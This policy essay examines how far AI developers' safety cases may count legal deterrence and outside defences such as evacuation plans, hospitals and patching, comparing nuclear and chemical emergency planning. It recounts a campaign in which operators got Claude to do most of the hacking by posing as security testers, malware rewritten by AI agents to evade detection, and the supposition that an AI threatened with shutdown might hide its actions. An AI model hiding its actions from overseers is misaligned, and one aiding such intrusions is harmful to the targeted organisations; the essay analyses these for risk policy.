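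A newer summary from the research company NSI (2024) agrees with Nagin on the point that matters most for a safety case, which is that the likelihood of being caught and punished deters people most. Both rank the severity of punishment last. The summary ranks speed second, whereas Nagin thinks the effect of speed is unclear even in theory, because some people would rather get a prison sentence over with.

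This evidence may not apply well to AI misuse. When Denmark lost its police, fraud rose less than robbery, presumably because passing patrols had never deterred fraudsters. Patrols would probably do just as little to deter someone who attacks a network from a bedroom or grows bacteria in a garage. The nearest equivalent to a patrol may be a warning from the AI developer that it has noticed a user's requests, but that is one of the developer's own safeguards.

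AI misuse is also easier to displace than street crime. The studies of patrols at high-crime spots found no material shift of crime to the surrounding streets, but an AI user who feels watched can easily switch to a model with downloadable weights.

A developer also cannot measure deterrence by counting convictions. Nagin points out that the number of arrests per reported crime leaves out the opportunities that people passed up because the risk looked too high. Deterrence worked in those cases, but nobody records them. Few prosecutions could mean either that people are afraid to misuse AI or that the police rarely catch those who do.

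### The anthrax letters

The 2001 anthrax attacks show how hard it can be to trace an attack, even for a rich country that makes it a priority. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) recounts that doctors identified all the cases within seven weeks, between 4 October and 20 November, but finding a culprit took almost seven years.

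The Amerithrax investigation involved 27 FBI and postal agents and 9,100 interviews, and reached six continents, according to the Harvard National Security Journal (2010). Investigators suspected one scientist, Steven Hatfill, but later ruled him out, as the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes. In August 2008, officials announced that they had been about to charge Bruce Ivins, an Army researcher, according to the document archive The Black Vault. Ivins had taken his own life before they could. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

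No court ever tested that finding. In 2011 a committee of scientists agreed that the FBI had identified the right strain of anthrax, but judged that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax in the letters came from (National Academies, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). The Associated Press (2011) reported that the committee's members did not contradict the FBI's conclusion about Ivins but thought officials had overstated the strength of the science.

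Someone noticed the attack quickly, and investigators eventually named a person within reach of the law, but nobody stood trial. A would-be attacker could conclude either that the state may pursue a biological attacker for years or that even the largest investigation of its kind may end without a conviction.

The investigators could also trace every scientist with access to Ivins's supply of anthrax, an advantage they might lack next time. If an AI model helps a novice make a pathogen at home, there is no such list to start from. America's new screening policy requires DNA suppliers to keep order records for at least eight years. Those records could partly replace the list if the attacker bought from a covered supplier, and so could an AI company's chat logs if the attacker used a model whose provider keeps them.

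Some attackers do not expect to live to face trial. On 1 January 2025, a truck exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel. Police said the driver, a soldier who shot himself just before the blast, had used ChatGPT to search for information about explosives. Nagin's evidence is about ordinary offenders, who stand to lose their freedom, jobs and the respect of their families. It gives no reason to think that the threat of prison deters someone who has already decided to die. The police can still stop such a person by discovering the plot in time, but that interrupts an attempt already under way and shouldn't also be counted as deterrence.

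### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, which it named GTG-1002, that used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded. The operators got Claude to help by claiming that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

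Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, it spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing the attack. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. People also chose the targets and decided what data to take.

Detection worked reasonably well here. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them, telling affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and coordinating with the authorities. The rest of the chain is much weaker:

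- Attribution: Anthropic itself concluded that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, with what Firstpost reports was high confidence. It did not publish the evidence for that link. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, more cautiously calls the group a "likely China nexus" actor.
- Response from China: the government rejected the claim, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025).
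- Prosecution: Anthropic named no individual and mentioned no charges, and no charges against anyone involved seem to have become public since.

The case therefore supports giving credit for Anthropic's monitoring and account bans, which are safeguards, but not for punishment. If Anthropic is right about who was behind the campaign, the operators worked for the same government that would have to hand them over.

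An American case from August 2026 suggests that official attribution does not solve this problem. The Justice Department linked a hacking operation to a company in Nanjing and said the company's clients included China's civilian intelligence agency and army. The Indian Express' *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* reports that the hackers had been active since at least 2018 and were still probing the networks of the Senate and a hospital in March 2026. The department said it had seized internet domains used by two of the company's hacking platforms. The seizure is a form of denial because it takes away tools, which the hackers can probably replace.

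The department also had to revise its announcement two days later. The first version gave the impression that the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA had all been victims. In the revised version, the department said that they were targets and that the hackers had breached only some of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*). A safety case that relied on the first version would have overstated the hackers' success.

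Governments can threaten other states with sanctions or retaliation, which may well influence what those states attempt. But this is foreign policy, and research on burglars and gun crime does not measure how well it works. An AI developer also has no control over whether its government would carry out such a threat.

### When criminals adopt the same methods

By 2026, GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. This makes attackers harder to trace, because a complex operation that once suggested a well-funded team, often a state's, may now be the work of one person with an AI model.

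Criminals are sometimes careless, however. Anthropic describes a French-speaking operator, suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who collected passwords and keys from 1.8 million Android apps. The operator exposed the address of one of their servers and several access codes for their messaging bots. Mistakes like these give the police leads. But the operator also sold stolen card details through a web address that imitated the French national police, which suggests they did not expect to be arrested.

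Anthropic says it shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. For a safety case, the useful figures would be how many of those tips led to an arrest, and how quickly. Courts convict people for AI-assisted crime when the police can reach them. In October 2024, for example, a Tokyo court gave a suspended prison sentence to a man who had used generative AI to create malware. But a few convictions don't show how likely the next offender is to be caught, which surely depends on whether the suspect is in the same city or in a country that refuses extradition.

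Deterrence by denial may also be weakening. Anthropic investigated a Russian-speaking espionage operator whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect the operator's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. In the past, attackers had more work to do each time defenders learned to recognise a tool. If the attacker's software can repair itself with little effort, most of that work disappears, and attackers have one less reason to give up.

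### Identity checks and reports to the police

An AI developer can try to strengthen legal deterrence by identifying its users. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that checks users' identities, for example through the American government's login service. The developer temporarily suspends users who repeatedly make suspicious requests. If the requests continue, it issues a warning and then bans the account. In the worst cases, an employee reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities.

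The developer tests only part of this system, using one team to look for ways around the identity check. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use. The report to the police doesn't affect the uplift calculation, because the calculation holds the number of attempts fixed. Leaving the report out is the cautious choice, since its effect depends on an outside agency that has made no promise to the developer.

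To claim more, the developer would need evidence that the name on the account belongs to the attacker. Stolen API keys, which let software use an AI model at the key owner's expense, link the attacker's activity to the owner's account. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attacker used a victim's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check on that account would have led the police to the victim.

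The developer would also need to know that the police can handle the reports. Suppose a hypothetical service has 500 million users, and one in ten million is planning a serious attack. Its monitoring flags all 50 of them, but also flags one in every 100,000 innocent users, or about 5,000 people. If the company forwarded every case, only about 1% of the people reported to the police would be dangerous. If its staff first ruled out 90% of the innocent users, that share would rise to about 9%. This would be far more manageable, but the police would still receive 500 reports on innocent people.

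Identity checks could reduce a model's uplift even without police action. An attacker who is afraid of leaving a record may avoid the monitored model and use a weaker one, in which case the monitored model has added nothing to that attack. The developer could reasonably count this as an effect of its own safeguard, but could not claim that society had become safer than before the release, because the attacker is still attempting the attack.

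### When there is no user to deter

Legal deterrence assumes that a person decided to do something wrong. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face, and investigators who traced the attack found that it came from a test that had gone out of control. Bernardi and colleagues say in a footnote to their causal chain that "operation" would be a more general term than "use", because some cases of lost control may involve no user.

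Without a user, the chain breaks at the second step, because the act can be traced only to a piece of software. The law can still threaten the company that ran the software, which may make the company more careful, but that concerns the developer's own liability and does not deter the agent. It is hard to see what would deter an agent, since it can't go to prison and has no family whose disapproval it might fear. The threat of a shutdown might influence a system that was pursuing a goal, but such a system could respond by hiding its actions instead of stopping them.

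GTG-1002 lies between this and ordinary crime. People gave the orders, so there was somebody to deter, but the operation needed fewer people than it would have without AI. This weakens legal deterrence because each accomplice is someone who might alert the police. If a plot needs ten people and each has an independent 5% chance of alerting the police, the chance that the police hear of it is about 40%. If AI agents replace nine of the ten, that chance falls to 5%.

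### Which attackers justify credit

| Attacker | Main break in the chain | Credit for fear of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a country with effective police, using a verified account, who wants to stay free | Police may not act on a report | Some, if local enforcement data support it |
| Criminal abroad | Arrest | Little, and none where the state shelters them |
| Hackers working for a state | Arrest | None |
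| Attacker ready to die | Fear of the penalty | None |
| AI agent acting without an order | No person to punish | None |

Even for the attackers in the top row, the credit should cover only new enforcement, such as a reporting scheme that did not exist when experts estimated the number of attempts. The credit will also usually be smaller than the percentage fall in attempts, because the people who are easiest to deter are probably not the most dangerous. Suppose 15 of 20 yearly attempts come from people who fear prison and five from people who don't, and that each attempt by the second group is twice as likely to succeed. If a new scheme halves the first group's attempts, total attempts fall by 37.5%, but successful attacks fall by only 30%. If the second group's attempts are ten times as likely to succeed, successful attacks fall by less than 12%.

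## Off-site emergency plans in nuclear and chemical safety

If a nuclear reactor leaks, the police can close roads, and local officials can evacuate residents or tell them to stay indoors. These measures reduce the harm, but the reactor's operator controls none of them. Nuclear regulators have therefore spent decades deciding how far a safety case may rely on such measures.

### The five levels of defence in depth

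Nuclear engineers arrange protection in layers, so that if one fails, the next can still prevent or limit the harm. They call this defence in depth. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes five levels in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996):

| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high-quality construction and operation |
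| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control systems, inspections and tests |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Safety systems and accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Extra equipment and accident management on site |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release of radioactive material | Off-site emergency response |

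The operator runs levels 1 to 4. Public authorities act at level 5, on the advice of the operator and the regulator, so evacuation is the closest nuclear equivalent of a downstream defence. Engineers originally counted only three levels, all inside the plant. They added off-site response later, and the 1986 Chernobyl accident drew attention to its importance.

The IAEA limits how far one level can make up for another. Prevention comes first, because a plant behaves less predictably once it has left its normal state. Operators may not use accident management at level 4 to excuse poor design at the earlier levels. Having several good levels does not justify running the plant without another, so operators must keep off-site plans even if the first four levels look strong.

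The levels also have to be independent of one another, partly because this makes the safety case easier to prove. Suppose an operator has to show that the chance of a large release is below one in a million. A single barrier would have to fail less than once in a million demands, which nobody can test. Three independent barriers that each fail once in 100 demands would all fail together only once in a million, and engineers can observe the failure rate of each one. But the calculation is wrong if a flood or a fire can disable all three, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers can't assume systems fail independently, even when they are deliberately designed to be different.

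### Whether an operator may assume an evacuation

In *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors what to expect of a safety case. It sets target levels, in millisieverts (mSv), for the radiation dose to anyone off the site in accidents that the plant's designers must plan for. People in Britain receive roughly 3 mSv a year from all sources.

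| How often the initial fault occurs | Dose level off the site |
|---|---|
| More than once in 1,000 years | 1 mSv |
| Once in 1,000 to 10,000 years | 10 mSv |
| Once in 10,000 to 100,000 years | 100 mSv |

To calculate the dose, the operator assumes that somebody stands at the worst spot, in the worst weather, for as long as the release lasts. The operator must also assume no emergency countermeasures except those "whose implementation is shown to be highly likely". The calculation can therefore include an evacuation only if the operator has evidence that it would happen.

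ONR is more permissive about the overall risk of death to a person living nearby. An operator estimates this risk realistically and may include countermeasures if the safety case justifies them. Operators seldom need to include them to meet the level ONR sets. ONR calculates that a facility which only just meets its targets for how often accidents may cause each dose would expose a neighbour to a risk of death of about one in 100,000 a year, even with no countermeasures. That is a tenth of the level ONR sets for a whole site.

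*Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a new edition that ONR has drafted for consultation, loosens the dose calculation by replacing "highly likely" with a general instruction to consider how confident the operator is that protective actions would happen. It is stricter in another respect, because it says operators should show that they have "practically eliminated" any release so early that people could not be protected in time, or so large that the protective measures would have no limit in area or duration. Unless such a release is physically impossible, the evidence has to come from levels 1 to 4, so an operator can't meet this test by pointing to a good evacuation plan.

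American regulators treat the two questions separately. *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance*, a siting rule in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires an applicant to assume a major release and draw two boundaries around the reactor. A person standing at the inner boundary for the first two hours must not receive more than 25 rem (250 mSv) to the whole body. For the outer boundary, the applicant assumes that a person stays there until the radioactive cloud has passed completely.

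The outer calculation gives no credit for evacuation. The inner one gives a little, since it counts only two hours of exposure and somebody who stayed longer could receive a higher dose. This is a modest assumption, because the reactor's owner controls access to the land inside that boundary. Evacuation also affects where a plant can be built. According to an early siting guide in the archive of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the zone between the boundaries should have few enough residents for the authorities to evacuate or otherwise protect them.

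The emergency plan is a separate licensing test. *Emergency Planning* (1980), a rule the NRC adopted the year after the Three Mile Island accident, requires plant owners to submit state and local governments' emergency plans along with their own. Before it licenses a plant, the NRC must find reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures ["can and will be taken"](#).

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases its finding about protective measures on a review by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which judges whether state and local plans are adequate and whether the authorities could carry them out. A newer set of licensing rules keeps both the 25-rem limit, in *Safety criteria for design-basis accidents*, and the finding about protective measures, in *Emergency preparedness*.

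A large American plant therefore needs an evacuation plan, but gets almost no credit for it when calculating doses. An AI developer could likewise first show that its own safeguards keep the risk below the threshold, and then show that hospitals or software vendors are ready in case the safeguards fail.

### Shoreham

When a licence depends on an outside defence, whoever provides that defence gains power over the licence. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) learned this at Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island, about 60 miles from Manhattan. LILCO announced the plant in the 1960s and expected it to cost around $70 million. By the time LILCO finished building it in the mid-1980s, the cost had passed $5 billion.

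The 1980 rule came into force during construction, so LILCO needed an emergency plan for the surrounding area. Long Island is narrow, and people living east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to leave. In February 1983, the Suffolk County legislature voted 15 to 1 that the area could not be evacuated safely, and the county refused to take part in planning. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, supported the county.

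The county had serious reasons. During the Three Mile Island accident, the governor of Pennsylvania advised only the few thousand pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, but more than 100,000 people left. If Long Islanders did the same, they would block the roads for those in most danger. Researchers working for the county also found that many bus drivers and volunteer firefighters expected to look after their own families first, so a plan that listed the drivers and buses accurately could still have failed.

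LILCO wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic and run the evacuation. A state court ruled in 1985 that a private company had no legal authority to do this. The NRC let the plant run at up to 5% of full power for testing, but problems with the plan still prevented it from getting a full licence.

The NRC then began to accept that a utility's plan could be enough where governments refused to take part, first in a 1986 ruling on Shoreham and then in a general rule the next year. NRC (1987) called state and local participation essential for the best possible planning, but concluded that Congress had not meant the lack of it to prevent the licensing of a nearly finished plant. The owner had to show that it had tried persistently to win the governments' cooperation, and that its own plan gave reasonable assurance of protecting the public. The NRC also assumed that officials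 would do their best in a real emergency, whatever they said beforehand, an assumption it calls the ["Realism Rule"](#).

 

Most officials would probably do their best in an emergency, but they also need a plan they have practised. A police chief who has never seen the evacuation routes may still send cars the wrong way. Similarly, an AI developer could assume that doctors will treat the victims of an attack, but the hospital may not have the right drug.

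The rule came too late for Shoreham. In February 1989, LILCO agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar in return for financial help, including higher electricity rates. The NRC granted a full-power licence that April, but the plant never entered commercial operation, and a public authority finished dismantling it in 1994.

Before 1987, the county and the state could block the licence by refusing to plan for emergencies. After that they had no formal veto, but the state still regulated LILCO's electricity rates, and the company was short of money. LILCO's customers, including the people the county was protecting, paid most of the bill through years of higher rates, although the plant never supplied them with electricity. Shareholders and federal taxpayers paid part of it.

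Seabrook, in New Hampshire, had a different outcome. Massachusetts, whose border is within ten miles of the plant, refused to plan for its own towns, so the plant's owners wrote a plan for them. The NRC granted a full-power licence in 1990. By then the delays and costs had helped to bankrupt the plant's main owner.

An AI developer should get agreement early from the outside organizations its safety case relies on. LILCO had spent billions before it learned that the county would not take part, which gave the company and the NRC a strong reason to accept a weaker plan. A developer will be under similar pressure if it waits until its model is ready for release to ask whether hospitals or water utilities will take part.

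### Chemical sites

European law avoids this kind of veto by making a public authority responsible for the plan. The EU's Seveso III Directive of 2012 covers sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. It is named after an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. Britain has similar rules in its Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015.

At the most hazardous sites, the operator writes an internal emergency plan and gives the authorities the information they need for an external one. A public authority (in Britain, the local council) must write the external plan. The authorities must review and test it at least every three years. British councils can charge the operator for preparing and testing the plan.

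The duty to share information matters as much as the money. After a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India leaked toxic gas in 1984, doctors treated thousands of people without reliable information about the gas. AI developers likewise have information that defenders need, such as which attacks a new model makes easier.

Britain divides the work at nuclear sites in much the same way. Public Health England's *REPPIR 2019 consequence assessment methodology* helps operators estimate the consequences of an accident and recommend to the local authority how far from the site its emergency plan should extend. In the United States, FEMA assesses off-site preparedness for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and bills the plant's licensee for the work.

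The operator remains responsible for safety under these arrangements. ONR's draft states that a nuclear licensee cannot delegate its prime responsibility. A chemical company must take all necessary measures to prevent a major accident, however good the council's plan is. The council must prepare for an accident but does not guarantee that nobody will be hurt.

### When the remedy does harm

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the authorities ordered a mass evacuation. By 2014, officials had attributed an estimated 1,793 deaths to evacuation and relocation, while no one was known to have died of radiation. Many of the dead were elderly people who suffered from the strain of moving or lost access to medical care. More than 50 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died during the evacuation or soon after.

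Moving frail patients in a hurry, without enough medical staff, was probably more dangerous for many of them than sheltering until proper transport arrived. But the figures don't show that everyone should have stayed. Some evacuees would have received much higher doses if they had, and it is hard to separate deaths caused by the evacuation from those caused by the wider disaster.

A safety case should therefore subtract the harm a defence causes, including in false alarms, from the harm it prevents. Suppose an evacuation prevents 300 deaths if a release is large, but causes 50 deaths whatever the size of the release. If the authorities evacuate ten times and only one release is large, the evacuations prevent 300 deaths and cause 500. An operator that counted only the 300 would claim a benefit when the evacuations had caused a net 200 deaths.

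Defences against AI misuse can have the same problem. A hospital that disconnects its network at the first sign of an intrusion may stop an attacker, but it also delays surgery and test results. If AI agents set off many false alarms, the disconnections could do more harm than the attacks.

### Four conditions for credit

Taken together, these cases suggest four conditions that a defence should meet before a developer takes credit for it.

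The defence must be independent of the first failure. Fukushima's off-site emergency centre was about five kilometres from the plant. The earthquake cut its power and communications, and its staff had to leave because it had no filters to keep out radioactive dust. A software vendor that relies on an AI model to write its patches could likewise lose this defence when it needs it, if attackers compromise the model.

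It must also be available on demand, meaning within the time the harm allows. ONR lets an operator claim an action by a plant's own staff only if they have enough time, adequate information about the fault, written procedures and suitable training. The same test would suit people outside the plant. Suffolk County's bus drivers would have struggled to meet most of these conditions.

Regular exercises are necessary because a defence can stop working without anyone noticing. If it breaks down at a rate of $\lambda$ per year, and a test every $T$ years finds the fault and leads to an immediate repair, the share of time for which it is out of order is roughly

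$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

when $\lambda T$ is small. At a breakdown rate of 10% a year, a test every three years leaves the defence out of order about 15% of the time, while a yearly test reduces this to 5%. The exercise has to involve the people who would respond. FEMA tested LILCO's plan in 1986 without the state or the county, so the test could not show how well their police would have worked with the company.

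Finally, somebody must have a binding duty to provide the defence. A law can impose this duty, as it does on British councils, and so can a contract. Even a reasonable expectation that people will help is much weaker than a binding duty.

| Defence | Independent of the first failure | Available on demand | Exercised | Bound owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External plan for a British chemical site | Mostly | Depends on the speed of the accident | At least every three years | Local council |
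| LILCO's plan for Shoreham | Mostly | Doubtful | Without the state or county | Only LILCO |
| City antibiotic stock against anthrax | Yes | If in date and nearby | If the city holds drills | Health agency, but not towards the developer |
| Volunteers who patch open-source software | No, since the model adds to their backlog | Often too slow | Through real repairs | None |

A defence counts in the calculation if it meets all four conditions, but the amount of credit it gets depends on how well it performs in exercises and how much harm the defence itself causes.

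### Whether outside defences should count at all

The best reason to count societal resilience in a safety case is that it changes the real risk. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, point out that a general-purpose model does no harm on its own. A model can help make a biological weapon only if someone wants one and can get the materials. A developer that leaves out everything that might stop this person overstates the risk.

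Developers have to describe outside defences accurately even if they want no credit for them. Leaving the defences out makes an estimate of total risk too high, which is at least cautious. But a defence such as DNA screening can raise uplift, and leaving it out then makes the estimate of uplift too low.

The main reason not to count societal resilience measures in a safety case is that the developer can't guarantee them. Although it can quickly repair its own classifier, it has no power to make a county direct traffic or a government buy vaccines. Counting these measures may also weaken the developer's motive to improve its own safeguards, much as a nuclear plant designer might build a thinner containment wall if evacuation counted towards meeting the dose limit.

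One answer is that safety cases already include many things nobody can guarantee. A nuclear operator doesn't control earthquakes, but it can estimate how often they happen and design for them. By the same reasoning, a developer could estimate the probability that a vaccine programme will work.

This answer is only partly convincing. Engineers have long records of earthquakes, and earthquakes don't depend on anyone's decisions. A government that closes a vaccine programme or a county that withdraws from an emergency plan can remove the whole defence in one decision, for reasons that past performance would not predict. That is why it matters that the defence has an owner who is legally bound to maintain it, although even a law can change.

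The effect on developers' motives is the more serious objection, and the nuclear rules largely deal with it. If a developer must first meet its threshold without counting outside defences, it cannot use a better vaccine programme to justify a worse classifier. It can then report a second, lower estimate of risk that includes the outside defences that meet the four conditions. This approach will sometimes block a release that would have been safe in practice, which seems acceptable for harms on the scale of a pandemic. For smaller, recoverable harms such as ordinary fraud, a regulator could reasonably base its decision on the second estimate.

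### Where the comparison fails

A nuclear plant has a fixed location, so American planners can draw a zone of about ten miles around it for evacuation and sheltering, and they know which schools, roads and hospitals the plan has to cover. A widely available AI model has no such zone, because a user in one country can use it to attack a water utility in another. No local authority could write the off-site plan, and nobody could run drills for everyone the plan would have to protect.

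Engineers also know how much radioactive material a plant contains and how it could escape, so they can test the plant against a few severe accidents that represent the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can list a complete enough set for AI, since developers of general-purpose models don't know where people will use them. They recommend working through representative applications in detail. This would help, but it would still leave out uses nobody had thought of.

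Reactor accidents also tend to leave more time to respond than AI attacks do. The IAEA notes that most reactor faults take a fairly long time to become severe accidents, so staff have a chance to repair systems and the authorities can prepare. An AI agent can break into a network within hours. An attacker would also look for the least prepared target, whereas the location of a reactor accident doesn't depend on how good the local evacuation plan is.

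The people whose help the plan requires are also in a weaker position in the AI case. Suffolk County knew it was near a reactor, studied the plan and refused to take part. A hospital cannot do the same if an AI developer relies on it without telling it.

A developer can partly make up for the missing zone by limiting what it claims. For cyberattacks, it could name 40 water utilities instead of relying on "society", share the relevant test results with them, pay for a yearly exercise and get their agreement in writing. It could then count those utilities' preparations in its safety case, but would have to assume that all other utilities were unprepared.

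## Who would answer for the defences a safety case assumes

A written agreement with 40 water utilities would make clear who had promised what, but most of the defences that safety cases assume have no such agreement behind them. A safety case needs a particular party to answer for each defence, and developers' own policy proposals leave open who that would be. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* first lists duties that the law should impose on developers, such as testing, outside evaluation and incident reports. It then lists investments in biological and cyber resilience, which Anthropic thinks no single actor can make alone because they need governments, industry and civil society. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise treats resilience as shared work for companies, governments and others, which leaves no particular party responsible for it.

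Anthropic's split does have a sensible consequence for risk estimates. Anthropic wants developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, covering the risk that remains after the mitigations "the developer has in place". On a natural reading, a developer could not count a vaccine programme it doesn't run. Anthropic also wants outsiders to be able to follow most of the reasoning from public information, so a developer that assumed good hospitals in its estimate would have to say so.

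The resilience part is mostly a list of jobs for public bodies. Anthropic wants governments to fund cybersecurity agencies to handle 10 to 100 times today's volume of vulnerability disclosures, each in under seven days. It also wants them to set binding patching schedules for critical infrastructure, send engineers to small utilities and hospitals, and keep a reserve of control equipment for power and water operators. It doesn't estimate what any of this would cost or say what share developers should pay, though it suggests that the industry could pool money for independent evaluators.

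These are requests, so nobody can count them in a safety case yet. A bigger disclosure agency would also send its reports to the same open-source maintainers, who are already overloaded and would remain so unless the patch-writing tools that Anthropic wants governments to fund work well.

### What the laws let a developer count

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is the clearest test of whether the law lets a developer rely on outside defences. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer applies "mitigations" to catastrophic risks. The law doesn't define "mitigations", so a developer could apparently list a public vaccine programme, and it would not have to show how well the programme works.

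The definition of catastrophic risk does limit one use of outside defences. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. Because serious injuries count, a developer can't exclude an attack just by assuming that hospitals would keep the victims alive.

Two other provisions could make a resilience claim enforceable. The first prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that cited a medical stockpile it knew had expired would probably break this rule. The second requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer that promises to check the stockpile every quarter violates the rule if it skips a check. This gives developers a reason to keep their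 frameworks vague, because they are less likely to violate a framework that promises less.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). That is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency.

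The people who run the defences would not learn much from that transparency. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These provisions do not require them to tell the hospital or utility concerned. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. A break-in that injures nobody, like the one at Australia's Medicare portal, would usually fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident.

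New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The act's text is nearly identical to that of California's SB 53, so it probably leaves the same gap. The version on the New York State Senate website and SB 53 both state, in the same words, that collective safety will depend "in part" on developers taking due care, but neither statement names who is responsible for the other part.

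New York requires large developers to contribute to the administrative costs of the office that oversees them, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. This money pays for supervision, not for outside defences.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to addressing outside defences. It lists the balance between offence and defence and the vulnerability of particular groups among the sources of risk developers should consider. A developer can therefore account for society's defences in its risk estimate, but the code sets no minimum standard of evidence for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the code as non-binding, but the EU's AI Act, which the code helps companies follow, is law. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of a model provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

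### Who pays damages when a defence fails

Fines of this kind go to public authorities, so victims have to rely on ordinary liability law. They could still do so under Anthropic's framework, because complying with a federal AI regime would not give a developer immunity from claims under state law.

A victim might sue for negligence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that AI developers owe their customers a duty of care and may owe one to third parties too. Victims may struggle to show that the harm was foreseeable, especially if an AI agent acted on its own. Under a long-standing English test, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts and that withstands logical scrutiny. If every AI company relied on government vaccine stocks without checking them, that practice might well fail the test.

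A developer could also argue that a user who jailbroke the model broke the chain of causation. It would have to prove who the user was and that the jailbreak happened, and possibly that its safeguards had been good enough. By the same logic, it might blame a hospital that ran out of antidote. That argument would be awkward if the developer's own safety case had predicted that some attacks would succeed and named the hospital as the remedy, because it would show that the developer had foreseen the harm.

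American courts sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a barge, which *Operational Agency* (2026) applies to AI. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \cdot L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Courts usually have to guess at $P$ and $L$, but the paper points out that an AI system's internal risk assessments can supply them. A safety case could do the same.

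Suppose a classifier costs $30 million a year. It would prevent expected losses of $50 million if society had no defences, but only $20 million if hospitals and software vendors perform as the safety case assumes. The company can then defend leaving the classifier out only if it had good reason to rely on those hospitals and vendors. *Operational Agency* calls a failure to test a model rigorously for jailbreaks strong evidence of a breach of duty. A court might take a similar view of a company that never checked the defences its argument depended on.

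Suing whoever ran the defence would usually be harder. American law generally bars damages claims against the federal government over policy choices, and closing a vaccine programme would probably count as one. Open-source licences normally disclaim liability, so a volunteer who never wrote a patch owes the victim nothing. A hospital has duties to its patients, but an AI company can't give it new duties by mentioning it in a safety case.

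That leaves the developer as the most likely defendant. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software put on sale after 9 December 2026, and they do not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. A victim would still have to show that the model was defective.

### What developers pay towards outside defences

By far the largest sum is the $25 billion that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has pledged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as going to causes "including technical solutions to AI resilience", so only part of it is for resilience. The company commitments it lists are much smaller:

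- OpenAI committed $50 million to AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity.
- Anthropic announced $10 million for research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects.
- Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund for work such as watermarking AI-generated media and public education.

None of these three pays directly for patching, disease surveillance or vaccines. Anthropic's $4 million for open-source security groups is closer to what a cyber safety case needs. For comparison, pledges for OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project total $500 billion over four years.

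A large pledge also isn't evidence that a particular defence works. A reviewer who knew that a billion dollars had been pledged for resilience research still wouldn't know whether one city's hospitals had enough antibiotics.

According to the report, spending is low partly because developers bear only some of the cost of the risks they create. Governments could change this with tax credits, insurance or liability rules, or by promising in advance to buy a product such as a vaccine.

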